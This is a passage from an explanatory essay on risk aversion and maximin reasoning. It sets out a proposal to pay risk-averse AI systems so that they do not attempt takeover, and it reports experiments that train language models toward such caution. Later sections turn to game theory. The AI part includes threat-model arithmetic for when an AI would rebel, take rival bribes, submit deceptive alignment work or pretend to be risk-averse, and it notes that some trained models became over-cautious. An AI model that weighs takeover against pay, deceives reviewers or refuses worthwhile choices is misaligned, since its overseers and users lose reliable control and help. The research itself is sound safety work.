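A maximin agent would be indifferent between these options, because either could leave it with nothing. Raising the payment to a million dollars, or the chance of payment to 99.9 per cent, would make no difference. Only a guaranteed payment would give it a preference, and one guaranteed cent would be enough. Money already in the AI's account might count as guaranteed, but only if the AI ignored the possibility of its developer going bankrupt or a software fault emptying the account. As with Harsanyi's two job offers, the agent's choice depends on which scenarios it considers.

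Maxmin expected utility does not make the deal affordable either if the agent's utility is proportional to money. Suppose the AI thinks that the chance of a successful takeover is between 30 and 70 per cent, and the chance of payment between 60 and 90 per cent. It uses the lowest probability for each option, so it compares a 30 per cent chance of the universe with a 60 per cent chance of the payment, and still wants half the universe. If it also has CARA utility with α = 0.01, $70 is enough, because there is an upper limit to the utility it can get from money.

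### How much risk aversion, and what kind?

Too much risk aversion would make the AI prefer stealing a small sum to cooperating. Suppose it can cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394, or steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of getting away with it. At α = 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing only 0.09. But once α is above about 0.072, the AI steals. As α grows further, its choice depends almost entirely on the chance of gaining something rather than the amount.

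A much lower level of risk aversion could still be useful. With α = 0.000001, the AI is close to risk-neutral about ordinary sums, and values an even chance of $2,001 or nothing at about $1,000. In the original example, it would want about $3.9 million not to rebel, or roughly $1,000 a day. Thornley and MacAskill think a developer could afford this if the AI's work were valuable enough. They therefore think a wide range of α values would be acceptable, which matters because nobody can set a model's α precisely.

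One argument for constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) over other kinds of risk aversion is that it puts a ceiling on utility. Without a ceiling, some prize would always be large enough to make rebellion worthwhile. Another is that an AI with CARA does not become more willing to gamble as it gets richer. This makes its choices easier to check during training, because the right choice does not depend on how much money the AI thinks it has, what it expects to earn later, or whether it counts its copies' money as its own.

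An AI might also abandon a preference after reasoning that it was foolish, and it does seem foolish to prefer a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of everything. But a CARA agent maximises expected utility, so it satisfies all four axioms discussed earlier and is safe from the usual money pumps. As with the rescue centres, it also has no reason to become risk-neutral when it repeats a choice or when many copies face it. These points remove some familiar reasons to abandon CARA, but they don't show that a real AI, which could only approximate CARA, would keep it.

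### Could the AI still prefer a takeover?

No payment works if the AI thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than the developer is to pay. Thornley and MacAskill accept that this may be true of extremely powerful AI systems. They hope to make deals with weaker systems first and use those systems' work to align the powerful ones. The weaker system could be the same AI earlier in training, when it might suspect that an apparent opportunity to take over was a test.

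A secure income would also make it hard to tempt the AI into attempting a takeover. Pay worth $800 for certain has a utility of 0.9997 at α = 0.01, so the AI would give it up only for a takeover with a better than 99.97 per cent chance of success. But the proposal might only delay takeover attempts until they are more likely to succeed, and the delay is valuable only if developers use it well.

Risk-averse agents care a great deal about preventing disasters, which might seem to give them a reason to take control. In Thornley and MacAskill's example, an AI likes blue paperclips and hates red ones, with α = 0.01 per paperclip. There is a 20 per cent chance that 2,000 red paperclips will appear. Rebelling cuts this risk to 10 per cent, because a successful takeover would prevent them from appearing. If the AI cooperates, the risk stays at 20 per cent, but it has a 51 per cent chance of receiving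 enough money to make 394 blue paperclips.

This AI's utility falls exponentially as red paperclips accumulate, so 394 blue paperclips offset about 98 per cent of the utility it loses in the disaster. Its choice therefore depends mainly on the chance of a disaster with no blue paperclips to offset it. That chance is 9.8 per cent if it cooperates and 10 per cent if it rebels, so the AI narrowly prefers to cooperate.

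This argument works only if the money would be useful during the disaster. If the disaster would also destroy whatever the AI had bought, or if only winning a war could prevent it, the relevant chances would be 20 per cent and 10 per cent, and the AI would rebel.

Aversion to disasters could also make the AI disobedient. An AI that valued only human welfare might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good but would slightly raise the chance of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent something worse. Payment solves only part of this problem. If the AI is 90 per cent sure that it could receive and spend its pay in a catastrophe, it will tolerate instructions that multiply the risk of catastrophe by about ten, but not by a thousand. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining CARA with the goal of maximising welfare, and prefer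 combining it with following instructions within fixed limits.

A takeover might also make the future more predictable, but this would barely change the payment a CARA agent would need to cooperate. An AI that spends its wages on paperclips may affect which people meet and which children they have, with unpredictable effects on the number of paperclips centuries later. An AI in control of the world would depend much less on what those people did. But the same uncertainty follows from cooperating with pay, cooperating without pay and failing to take over, and for a CARA agent it multiplies the average of exp(−αX) by the same factor in all three cases. If a successful takeover would produce 1,000 paperclips, the payment needed rises from 392.95 paperclips to at most 393.18, however large the uncertainty.

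### Rival offers and threats

If a developer can buy an AI's cooperation for $394, an outsider might be able to buy it too. The AI's choice would depend much more on how likely it thinks the outsider is to pay than on the size of the offer. If it sees a 51 per cent chance of getting the $394 from the developer and at most a 50 per cent chance that the outsider will pay, it will side with the developer even if the outsider offers the whole universe. But if it thinks the outsider is 60 per cent likely to pay, an offer of $180 is enough.

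Thornley and MacAskill expect the AI to trust its developer more than it trusts outsiders, because the developer can make public commitments and build a record of paying, and an approach from an outsider might be a test. But developers control nearly everything the AI sees and often test models with invented scenarios, so the AI has reason to doubt their offers too. To address this, a developer could reserve a channel for genuine offers or set up a charitable trust with a legal duty to pay.

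The developer could also cut off the AI's pay at some point, perhaps after a change of management. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 would give this risk little weight, even though over many years it might seem greater than the risk of one escape attempt, because the agent cares mostly about the next few hundred dollars. At $10 a day it will earn $400 in 40 days, and trying to escape now would put that money at risk.

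Threats may be harder to deal with than bribes. An outsider might threaten to destroy whatever the AI values unless the AI helps them. The AI's decision would then depend on how much its choice changes the chance of the worst outcome. If the developer can monitor the AI more closely than the outsider can, and will compensate it for reporting threats, the AI has good reason to report them. But compensation would not help if the threatened harm were large and irreversible, and a developer would presumably be unwilling to make an equally terrible threat in return.

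### Work that is hard to check

Paying an AI for work is easiest when the developer can check the result. Suppose proving a theorem would help safety researchers and lower the AI's chance of a successful takeover from 50 to 49 per cent. A risk-neutral AI would require almost 2 per cent of the universe as payment for the proof. A risk-averse AI with α = 0.01 would accept $1.99, even if it remained free to rebel afterwards.

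Research on aligning AI systems is much harder to check. A misaligned AI could be paid for a plan that looked sound but made a later takeover easier. Thornley and MacAskill suggest auditing parts of the work in depth, asking a different AI to criticise it, or paying only once people can judge it properly. If good work would reduce the AI's chance of a takeover from 50 per cent to zero, and the AI thinks the developer is 51 per cent likely to pay eventually, the payment needed is again $394. It rises to about $633 if the AI must wait five years.

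Paying a risk-averse AI for good work can succeed only if the AI thinks good work is more likely to earn the payment than bad work is, and more likely to earn it than a takeover is to succeed. If a bad plan has a 60 per cent chance of fooling the reviewers and a good plan has only a 51 per cent chance of convincing them, risk aversion makes the bad plan more attractive. A developer could instead pay an ordinary wage whether or not it adopts the plan, and add a bonus years later if the work turns out to be good. The AI would then have no financial reason to produce a plan that merely looked convincing. But it would have to believe that people would survive, judge its work correctly and keep their promise to pay.

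A related worry is that a well-paid AI would stop trying. Thornley and MacAskill point out that a utility function describes choices between gambles, not effort. People often work less hard for an extra dollar when they are rich because they dislike effort, but an AI may not share that dislike.

### Would failed takeovers give a better warning?

Some of the same considerations could favour risk-neutral or even risk-seeking AI systems. Such an AI might attempt a takeover that would probably fail, and the attempt might convince companies and governments that the danger was real. A risk-averse AI might wait quietly, or accept a deal that provided less dramatic evidence of the danger. Companies might also retrain any model that took a deal until they had one that didn't, which could select for AIs that hide their goals better.

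The obvious drawback is that the attempt might succeed. An attempt would probably have to get quite far to persuade sceptics, and an AI that could get that far would be more likely to succeed. Many failures would also be ambiguous, and the company involved might keep them secret. A risk-averse AI could provide a safer demonstration. Anyone with access to it could give it $100, tell it to donate the money to a particular charity and promise not to punish it, then see whether it spent the money on something else.

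A failed takeover would probably still alarm people more than a misspent $100. But developers could also pay risk-averse AIs to find security flaws, monitor other AIs and do safety research, without having to rely on a takeover failing. Risk aversion therefore seems better for widely used systems. Risk-seeking AIs make more sense in small experiments under tight security.

### Training on small gambles

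The most direct way to make an AI risk-averse is to offer it choices between real sums of money, reward the choices a CARA agent would make, and let it spend its winnings. The stakes have to be low to limit the expense and the danger, but at low stakes a CARA agent behaves almost like a risk-neutral one. With α = 0.01, an even chance of $10 or nothing is worth about $4.88 to the agent, only 12 cents less than its expected value.

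Thornley and MacAskill also propose paying the AI during ordinary reinforcement learning, with payments set so that its utility rises in proportion to its reward. For example, an AI with α = 0.01 might receive $69 for a reward of 1 and $29 for a reward of 0.5. It would then be indifferent between a certain reward of 0.5 and an even chance of 1 or 0. The policy that earned the most reward would also be best for a CARA agent, so an AI that was risk-neutral about money would tend to score worse. But an AI that ignored the money and pursued the reward itself would do just as well, so a high score would not show that the AI had become risk-averse about money.

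A misaligned AI might also pretend to be risk-averse. Thornley and MacAskill hope that training can make an AI risk-averse before it is able to deceive its developers. They cite an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. This suggests the behaviour is easy to learn, but an AI that was pretending would behave the same way.

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether risk aversion learned at low stakes persists at very high ones. They trained the small open model Qwen3-8B on hypothetical gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it choices with astronomically large prizes. In each choice, a "cooperate" option was best for an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) and α = 0.01, while a "rebel" option had a higher expected value. They found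 that risk aversion carried over at least partially across 98 orders of magnitude.

| Training method | What it involves | Cooperate rate at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitating worked answers by a CARA agent | About 70% |
| Tie training | The same, but some questions have options that tie for best | About 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | Learning to prefer a CARA agent's answers to a risk-neutral agent's | 52% |
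| Activation steering | Adding a "risk-averse" signal to the model's internal activity | 39% |

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in larger and smaller Qwen models and in models from the Gemma and Llama families. They conclude that the method is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. An AI that cooperated 70 per cent of the time would have less than a 3 per cent chance of cooperating ten times in a row, if each occasion were independent.

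A model could score highly at large stakes without having learned CARA's utility function. In one of the benchmark's medium-stakes questions, an agent with $70,000 chooses between an 86 per cent chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78 per cent chance of gaining $890,000, and loses everything it has if the bet fails. A CARA agent takes the smaller prize because the chance of ruin is 14 per cent instead of 22 per cent. A model could answer such questions correctly just by choosing the option with the lower chance of a loss. That rule might be enough to prevent a rebellion, but it would also make the model refuse many good bets.

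### Training a cautious character

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a general disposition instead of answers to gambles. They wrote a "constitution", a list of first-person statements describing a CARA agent with α = 0.01. In one, which begins "I am risk-averse, not timid", the agent still accepts small risks that are clearly worthwhile.

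The model being trained then responded to 960 everyday situations, such as whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid one. A second copy of the model, with the constitution in its prompt, scored each word of the responses by how likely it would have been to write that word. Training moved the first copy towards the second, so that it behaved more as though it had the constitution in its own prompt. None of the situations used the benchmark's format, which gives a menu of options and states probabilities.

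Dhoot and colleagues tried twelve versions of the constitution on four models. The table gives the average cooperate rate at medium, high and astronomical stakes. The last column shows the best of three methods from Zhang and colleagues for training directly on the benchmark's format: supervised fine-tuning, tie training and direct preference optimisation.

| Model | Untrained | Best character training | Same constitution in the prompt | Best training on the benchmark's format |
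|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 54% | 85% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 39% | 86% | 43% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 86% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 91% | 88% | 89% |

All four models could follow the constitution when it was in their prompt, but only the Gemma models learned to behave almost the same way without it. The comparison slightly favours character training, because it uses the best of twelve versions for that method and a single run for each of the others. For Gemma-4-31B, the cooperate rate ranged from 45 to 91 per cent depending on how the version was worded. Rules about what to do in a given situation worked less well than statements about what kind of agent the model is.

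The pattern reversed when Dhoot and colleagues changed the format. They hid the gamble in a longer piece of work, required the model to act through a software tool, replaced numbers with words, or asked it to divide a budget. Across these tasks, the character-trained Qwen models made the CARA choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time, against at most 57 per cent for the other training methods. The Gemma models did so 77 and 75 per cent of the time, less often than the best alternatives. The benchmark's prompt included an instruction to reason briefly, which the new tasks lacked. Its absence may explain the Qwen models' improvement, since they typically wrote thousands of tokens before dividing the budget.

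Gemma-4-31B had the highest cooperate rate but was also the most over-cautious model. In 64 calibration questions, a favourable gamble was the right choice for an agent with α = 0.01 but not for one with α = 0.10. Gemma-4-31B took the gamble every time before character training and never afterwards. When asked to divide a budget, it put nothing into the gamble. Gemma-4-12B chose correctly 59 per cent of the time, and the Qwen models 97 and 98 per cent. Gemma-4-31B had answered all these questions correctly with the same constitution in its prompt, so it seems to have learned the caution the constitution describes but not the limits on that caution. By Thornley and MacAskill's reasoning, such a model might be unlikely to attempt a takeover but willing to steal small sums.

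### Side effects

Thornley and MacAskill warn that training one trait can change others, so a model that learns to act cautiously might also become timid or unambitious. Dhoot and colleagues found little change in general knowledge and only modest changes in power-seeking, but all four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards to larger later ones. The table averages the results for the twelve constitutions.

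| Model | Preferred immediate reward before training | After character training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55% | 68% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 33% | 72% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 25% | 43% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7% | 26% |

As a control, Dhoot and colleagues trained each model to behave like the friendly curator of a small-town mineral museum. This raised Qwen3.8-27B's preference for immediate rewards from 33 to 53 per cent, so the change in that model was probably due partly to the training method itself and not only to risk aversion. The control training had no such effect on Gemma-4-31B.

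An AI that prefers immediate rewards would be harder to motivate with a payment made years later, which is one of the main ways to pay for work that is hard to check. If it discounted future money at 50 per cent a year instead of 10, the payment it would want after five years would rise from $633 to about $3,000. That is still affordable, but no delayed payment, however large, would motivate an AI that hardly cared about the future.

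### Whose attitude to risk should an assistant have?

So far, the AI has been choosing for itself, but an assistant usually makes decisions with someone else's money or health at stake. Its own attitude to risk may be quite wrong for that person. Suppose a user values a 50% chance of $1,000 at $400, which corresponds to an α of about 0.0008. An assistant that applied its own α of 0.01 would value the same gamble at $69, and would give it up on the user's behalf for $70.

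Thornley and MacAskill compare the assistant to a hedge-fund trader who is cautious about their own pay but whose bonus gives them a reason to take risks with the fund's money. A developer could create a similar incentive by making the AI's utility rise in proportion to the user's. The AI would then rank gambles exactly as the user would, but the developer would first have to find out the user's attitude to risk.

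Dhoot and colleagues tried a simpler solution, a constitution under which the model should be cautious only with its own resources and follow the user's preferences when acting for a user. The best character-trained version of Gemma-4-31B chose the CARA option in 26 per cent of questions about a user's money, close to the untrained model's 21 per cent. With tie training, which involved no such instruction, the rate was 81 per cent. A higher rate scores better on the benchmark, but it would be worse for a user who wanted to maximise expected value. Gemma-4-12B distinguished less clearly between its own resources and the user's, choosing the CARA option for users 57 per cent of the time.

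Assistants may also become cautious without anyone intending it. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. A 10 per cent increase in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2 to 8 per cent fall in its appetite for risk. The effect persisted despite prompts meant to counteract it, and influenced the models' economic forecasts. Ouyang and colleagues warn that this caution could discourage worthwhile risks. That would matter most in fields such as finance and healthcare, where people are increasingly considering language models for decisions under uncertainty (*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, 2025).

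Matching the user's attitude to risk is a sensible default when the user bears the loss, but much less so when other people do. A user who enjoys risk can reasonably tell an assistant to gamble with their savings, but not to drive their car faster through a town. Thoma's moral proxy problem is a further complication, because a developer responsible for thousands of copies of an assistant may have good reason to want an attitude to risk that differs from the individual user's. An adjustable risk setting would therefore need limits, and someone other than the user would have to set them.

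## How do worst-case players fare against other players?

Other players, unlike the weather, can respond to an agent's caution. An opponent who expects the agent to back down may act more aggressively, and a partner who expects it to play safe may play safe too. How well maximin works therefore depends on how far the players' interests conflict and on what the other players know.

### Zero-sum games

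The case for maximin is strongest in two-player zero-sum games. *Man versus Nash* (Shachat, Swarthout and Wei, 2011) reports an experiment with one such game, *Pursue-Evade*, in which the first player wins points from the second when their choices match.

| First player's payoff | Second plays Left | Second plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| First plays Left | 1 | 0 |
| First plays Right | 0 | 2 |

If the first player plays Left with probability p, its average payoff is p against Left and 2(1 − p) against Right. The first player can guarantee itself the most by choosing p = 2/3, which makes both averages 2/3, so its security level is 2/3. The second player can keep the first player's average at exactly 2/3 by also playing Left with probability 2/3.

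John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a finite two-player zero-sum game where players may randomise, the highest average payoff the first player can guarantee equals the lowest average the opponent can hold them to. The players' maximin strategies therefore form an equilibrium. In the example game, the first player cannot average more than 2/3 against an opponent who plays maximin, and the opponent cannot push that average below 2/3 if the first player plays maximin. But maximin also averages 2/3 against an opponent who always plays Right, although the first player could get 2 every time.

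When the players' interests partly coincide, the opponent can still hold a player down to its security level, but doing so may also hurt the opponent. A maximin player may therefore be defending itself against an attack that the opponent has no reason to make.

### Chicken and the stag hunt

In *Chicken*, two drivers head towards each other, and each can yield or hold course. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

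| | Other yields | Other holds |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Hold | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A maximin player always yields, because yielding pays at least 1 and holding can pay 0. The game has two equilibria in which one driver yields and the other holds, and a third in which both randomise. If the opponent yields with probability q, yielding pays 1 + 2q on average and holding pays 4q. These are equal when q is 1/2, so in the mixed equilibrium each driver yields half the time and averages 2. Two maximin players get 3 each, which is more than they would average in the mixed equilibrium.

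But an opponent that knows it faces a maximin player will hold course and take 4, leaving the maximin player with 1. An expected-value player would also yield to an opponent that had committed itself to holding. Unlike a maximin player, which always yields, an expected-value player holds when it thinks the opponent is more than 50 per cent likely to yield, which gives an uncommitted opponent a reason to be careful.

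In a *stag hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunt hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A maximin player hunts the hare and gets 3 whatever its partner does. An expected-value player hunts the stag if it is more than 75 per cent sure that its partner will too. With constant absolute risk aversion and α = 1, it would need to be about 97 per cent sure. Maximin reduces the player's own payoff by at most 1 here, but it can cost a partner more, since one that hunts the stag trusting the maximin player to join in gets nothing instead of 4.

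### When maximin guarantees the equilibrium payoff

Game theorists call a game *unprofitable* if equilibrium play gives a player no more than it could have guaranteed itself. In *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) revisit an example that Harsanyi discussed in 1964.

| | Second plays x | Second plays y |
|---|---|---|
| First plays x | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
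| First plays y | 1, 4 | 2, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, the first player chooses x with probability 4/5 and the second with probability 1/2, and their average payoffs are 1.5 and 1.6. Their maximin strategies, which are to choose x with probabilities 1/4 and 2/5, guarantee them the same averages whatever the other player does. But if the first player uses the equilibrium strategy and the second always chooses y, the first player's average falls to 0.4.

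Maximin looks clearly better for a player that does not know what to expect, but two maximin players are not in equilibrium. If the second player knew that the first was using maximin, it could always play x and average 3.25 instead of 1.6. The first player would still get 1.5, so in this game an opponent can benefit from a player's caution without harming that player.

People do not reliably play either equilibrium or maximin strategies. *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games* (Morgan and Sefton, 2002) tested two such games. Neither strategy accounted for more than 53 per cent of choices in either game, and players did not settle on one of them as the experiment went on. How well each strategy predicted choices depended on how risky the equilibrium strategy was.

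Shachat and colleagues used a simpler unprofitable game. Gambling pays 2 or nothing, depending on the other player's choice, and playing safe always pays 1. In equilibrium both players gamble half the time and average 1, which each could guarantee by playing safe. People played 200 rounds, and from round 24 onwards a computer secretly replaced their opponent and gambled exactly half the time. Both choices then had the same average payoff, so an expected-value player would have been indifferent.

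In one of the two roles, 10 of the 15 people gambled significantly less than half the time over the last 100 rounds. In the other, the share of rounds in which people gambled ranged from zero to about 70 per cent. Some people seem to want security, but ordinary risk aversion would also lead them to prefer a sure payoff of 1 to an even chance of 2 or nothing.

In *Learning in unprofitable games*, Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (2025) studied learning processes in a class of unprofitable games with three actions per player. Neither the pure equilibrium strategy nor the pure maximin strategy was a stable resting point under these processes, and play could cycle instead.

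### When two maximin players beat two equilibrium players

Hargreaves Heap and Seven mainly ask whether maximin can do better than equilibrium play. They ask this about people who see the world as zero-sum and treat every interaction as a contest. In one of their examples, each player has three actions and may not randomise.

| | Other plays x | Other plays y | Other plays z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play x | 1, 1 | 2, 9 | 7, 8 |
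| Play y | 9, 2 | 5, 5 | 3, 4 |
| Play z | 8, 7 | 4, 3 | 6, 6 |

The worst payoffs are 1 for x, 3 for y and 4 for z, so two maximin players both choose z and get 6 each. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose y, which gives them 5 each. When a maximin player meets someone playing y, the maximin player gets 4 and the other player gets 3.

An opponent that knows it faces a maximin player can raise its payoff to 7 by switching to x, but this also raises the maximin player's payoff to 8. Two players who keep responding to each other will plausibly end up with 5 each, so maximin players do better than responsive players both when each kind plays its own kind and when the two kinds play each other.

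When a player knows what its opponent will do, maximin by definition can't beat a best response. Against an opponent that has already settled on z, for example, x yields 7 and z yields only 6. Maximin does better in the comparison because it changes how others behave, so the example is a better argument for being known to use maximin than for choosing it separately in each game.

The example also depends on the ban on randomising. If the payoffs are utilities and players can randomise, the maximin strategy is to play y and z with equal probability. Two such players average 4.5, less than the 5 they would get in the equilibrium.

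Another of Hargreaves Heap and Seven's games avoids this problem. It is symmetric, so the table needs to show only one player's payoffs.

| Own action | Other plays x | Other plays y | Other plays z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| y | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| z | 8 | 4 | 3 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose x half the time and y and z a quarter of the time each, and they average 5.75. The maximin strategy, which plays y with probability 5/8 and z with probability 3/8, guarantees 5.5. But two players who both use it average 6.125, because each avoids x to protect itself, and this happens to help the other.

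### Would maximin players survive in a population?

Hargreaves Heap and Seven show that competition need not eliminate maximin players. The economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued in the 1950s that competition removes firms that do not behave as though they were maximising profits. If the same were true of decision rules, maximin players would gradually disappear. In the game just described, players who always use one of the two strategies get the following averages.

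| Player's strategy | Against a maximin player | Against an equilibrium player |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 6.125 | 5.75 |
| Equilibrium | 5.625 | 5.75 |

If all players are either maximin or equilibrium players, a maximin player does better on average whenever it has some chance of meeting another maximin player. Maximin could therefore spread through a population of equilibrium players, but not the other way around.

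However, a newcomer that always played y would average 7.625 against maximin players, so it would spread among them. Maximin players would get 6.5 against it, more than they get from each other. Hargreaves Heap and Seven use a similar case to argue that a rule can become less common in a population without harming those who follow it. The distinction is reasonable, but relying on it means giving up part of the case against Alchian and Friedman, whose argument was about survival.

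In the earlier game without randomising, maximin players do better than the others only when they make up more than a quarter of the population. If a share m of the population plays z, the maximin choice, the rest play y, and players meet at random, those playing z average 4 + 2m and those playing y average 5 − 2m.

An arms race shows how maximin can benefit everyone who uses it and still lose out. Two countries each divide 100 units of resources between weapons and production. Each then gets a share of their combined production equal to its share of their combined weapons. In equilibrium, each spends 50 units on weapons and ends up with 50.

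A maximin country prepares for an opponent that spends all 100 on weapons. That opponent would produce nothing, so the two would share only the maximin country's output, and it spends just 41.4 on weapons to avoid giving up too much of that output. Two maximin countries therefore end up with 58.6 each. But if a maximin country meets one that spends 50, the equilibrium amount, the maximin country gets 49.2 and the other gets 59.4. Whatever the mix of the two kinds, countries that spend 50 get about 0.8 more on average. If countries copied whatever did best, they would all end up spending 50 and getting 50 each, less than the 58.6 they would get if they all played maximin.

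### How general is this?

Suppose we add a bonus to a player's payoff whenever the other player takes a certain action. The player cannot influence the bonus, so its best responses and the game's equilibria stay the same. But the bonus can change which outcome is worst for the player, and therefore which action a maximin player chooses. Games that differ only by such bonuses or penalties are *strategically equivalent*.

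Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that for any equilibrium of a finite two-player game, there is a strategically equivalent game in which the equilibrium payoffs are unchanged and maximin guarantees each player their equilibrium payoff. If both players randomise in the equilibrium, and one has at least three actions and the other at least two, there is also an equivalent game in which two maximin players do better than the equilibrium by any chosen margin. Under further conditions, they can do better than every equilibrium of the same game.

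The same method can reverse the ranking. In one version of the game whose equilibrium payoff was 5.75, the equilibrium payoff is 5.25, and two maximin players get 6 each by playing z. Adding 1 to a player's payoff when the other plays y and subtracting 1 when the other plays z leaves the equilibrium payoff at 5.25, because the other player chooses y and z equally often in equilibrium. Maximin players still play z, but now get only 5 each. Knowing how players respond to each other is therefore not enough to tell which rule will leave them better off.

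Hargreaves Heap and Seven also prove that, apart from exceptional cases, a small enough change to the payoffs does not alter these rankings. If two maximin players beat every equilibrium in a game, they still do so after the change. The same is true of games in which an equilibrium beats maximin.

If two maximin players have only two actions each, they cannot both do better than in every equilibrium. In Chicken, for example, both drivers do better than in the mixed equilibrium, but each of the other two equilibria is better for one of them. In some games where just one player has a third action, both players can do better than in every equilibrium.

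Hargreaves Heap and Seven compared maximin with equilibrium play in all 60,480 symmetric games with three actions and no tied payoffs, allowing only pure strategies. A third of these games have exactly one equilibrium. Among that third, the two rules lead to the same outcome in about 73 per cent. Both players do better under equilibrium play in 23 per cent and better under maximin in 4 per cent. Maximin can therefore do better without exceptional payoffs, but equilibrium play does better about six times as often in these games.

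Failed coordination can narrow the gap. In another of their games, two equilibria give the players payoffs of (4, 2) and (3, 5), but both players get nothing if they aim for different equilibria. If each player picks an equilibrium at random, both average 1.75, less than the 2 that maximin guarantees. A maximin player also needs to know only its own payoffs, and a maximin strategy is easier to compute than an equilibrium.

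The worst case can depend on something the other player would never do. Suppose two firms choose how much to produce, and each earns 12 minus their combined output on every unit it sells. In equilibrium, each produces 4 and earns 16, if it has the capacity. A maximin firm assumes that its rival will produce at full capacity. If each firm's capacity is 6, two maximin firms produce 3 each, and the lower output raises their profits to 18 each. With a capacity of 10, each produces 1 and earns only 10. With a capacity of 12 or more, neither produces anything.

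Maximin can also prevent free-riding. Suppose two players each invest in protecting a shared system, which is safe if either player's measures work. A maximin player invests as though the other will do nothing. When protection is worth little compared with its cost, two maximin players do better than two equilibrium players, who invest too little because each relies on the other. When protection is worth more, maximin players do worse because they duplicate each other's effort.

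### Which equilibrium does a population settle on?

Less extreme caution can also affect the outcome when a game has several equilibria. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) studies a large population whose members repeatedly meet at random. From time to time, one member reconsiders its action. It usually chooses the one with the highest certainty equivalent, given what the rest of the population is doing, but occasionally makes a mistake. The certainty equivalent uses the CARA formula, with a negative α for agents that like risk.

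As mistakes become rarer, the population spends almost all its time at the equilibrium that takes the most mistakes to leave. In the stag hunt above, risk-neutral hunters switch from stag to hare if more than a quarter of the others do so by mistake. They switch back only if more than three quarters of the others hunt the stag. The population therefore settles on the hare, although everyone would be better off hunting the stag.

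Mohammadi and colleagues prove that in symmetric games with two actions, greater risk aversion favours the safest equilibrium, while greater risk-seeking favours the one with the highest payoff. In the stag hunt, their formula predicts that the population will settle on the stag only if its members are risk-seeking enough that α is below about −0.61. If a hare is worth 1 instead of 3, a risk-neutral population settles on the stag, but one with α above about 0.61 settles on the hare. These thresholds assume that all mistakes are equally likely. If mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer, the thresholds move but the pattern stays the same.

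The conflict disappears when the safest equilibrium also has the highest payoff, because the population then settles on it whatever its attitude to risk. The results apply to large populations over the very long run. When mistakes are rare, a population could stay at its starting equilibrium for a very long time.

Caution can also help players coordinate. In *The evolution of ambiguous beliefs* (Galeazzi and Rich, 2025), simulated agents competed in 400 randomly generated decision problems or games at a time. Each problem had a set of probability distributions. Maxmin agents used the whole set, while each expected utility maximiser drew one distribution from it at random. Other agents minimised their largest expected regret. After each generation, the worst-performing tenth of agents were replaced, and the replacements were more likely to use the more successful rules.

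| Environment | Which rules did best |
|---|---|
| Choices without other players, 3 actions | Minimising regret |
| Choices without other players, 5 or 7 actions | Expected utility |
| Random games, 3 actions | Expected utility, maxmin and minimising regret about equal |
| Random games, 7 actions | Expected utility, though the others sometimes survived |
| Coordination games | Maxmin or minimising regret |

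In a coordination game, the best reply to any action is the same action. Maxmin agents with the same set of distributions make the same choice, whereas expected utility maximisers with different beliefs may not. To test whether this was the whole explanation, Galeazzi and Rich gave all the expected utility maximisers the same belief. The maximisers still usually lost, partly because a randomly chosen belief often led them to agree on a poor option. In Galeazzi and Rich's example, two people could meet at a bar or in a bathroom. Expected utility maximisers may go to the bathroom because each thinks the other will be there, while agents with less definite beliefs give more weight to the bar being a better place to meet.

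This is an advantage when players know little about each other. But the expected utility maximisers in the simulations never learned from experience. Agents that updated their beliefs after each meeting could learn what others usually do and match it, so the results are weaker evidence about players who meet often.

### Caution in bargaining

Bargaining usually punishes risk aversion. Suppose two players must agree on how to split $100 and get nothing if they fail. *Nash's bargaining solution* predicts the split that maximises the product of their utility gains. If one player has square-root utility and the other is risk-neutral, the first player's share x maximises

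√x · (100 − x).

The maximum is where 100 − x = 2x, so the risk-averse player gets about $33 and the risk-neutral player gets $67. Two risk-neutral players would get $50 each. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that under this solution a player does better when its opponent is more risk-averse, provided the players are bargaining over riskless outcomes.

Comparing the risk of a breakdown that each player would accept for one more dollar helps explain this. At an even split, the risk-neutral player would accept a risk of about 2 per cent and the more cautious player only about 1 per cent, so the cautious player has more reason to give way. When the cautious player gets $33 and the risk-neutral player gets $67, both would accept about 1.5 per cent.

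A more risk-averse player gets an even smaller share. Against a risk-neutral opponent, a player with constant absolute risk aversion gets about $44 when the risk-aversion coefficient α is 0.01, $22 when it is 0.1 and less than $5 when it is 1.

A maximin player's behaviour depends on what it thinks the other player might demand. Suppose both players name an amount at the same time, and neither gets anything if the total exceeds $100. If the other player might demand the full $100, no demand guarantees the maximin player anything, so it is indifferent between all of them. If it is sure the other player will demand at most $90, it demands $10.

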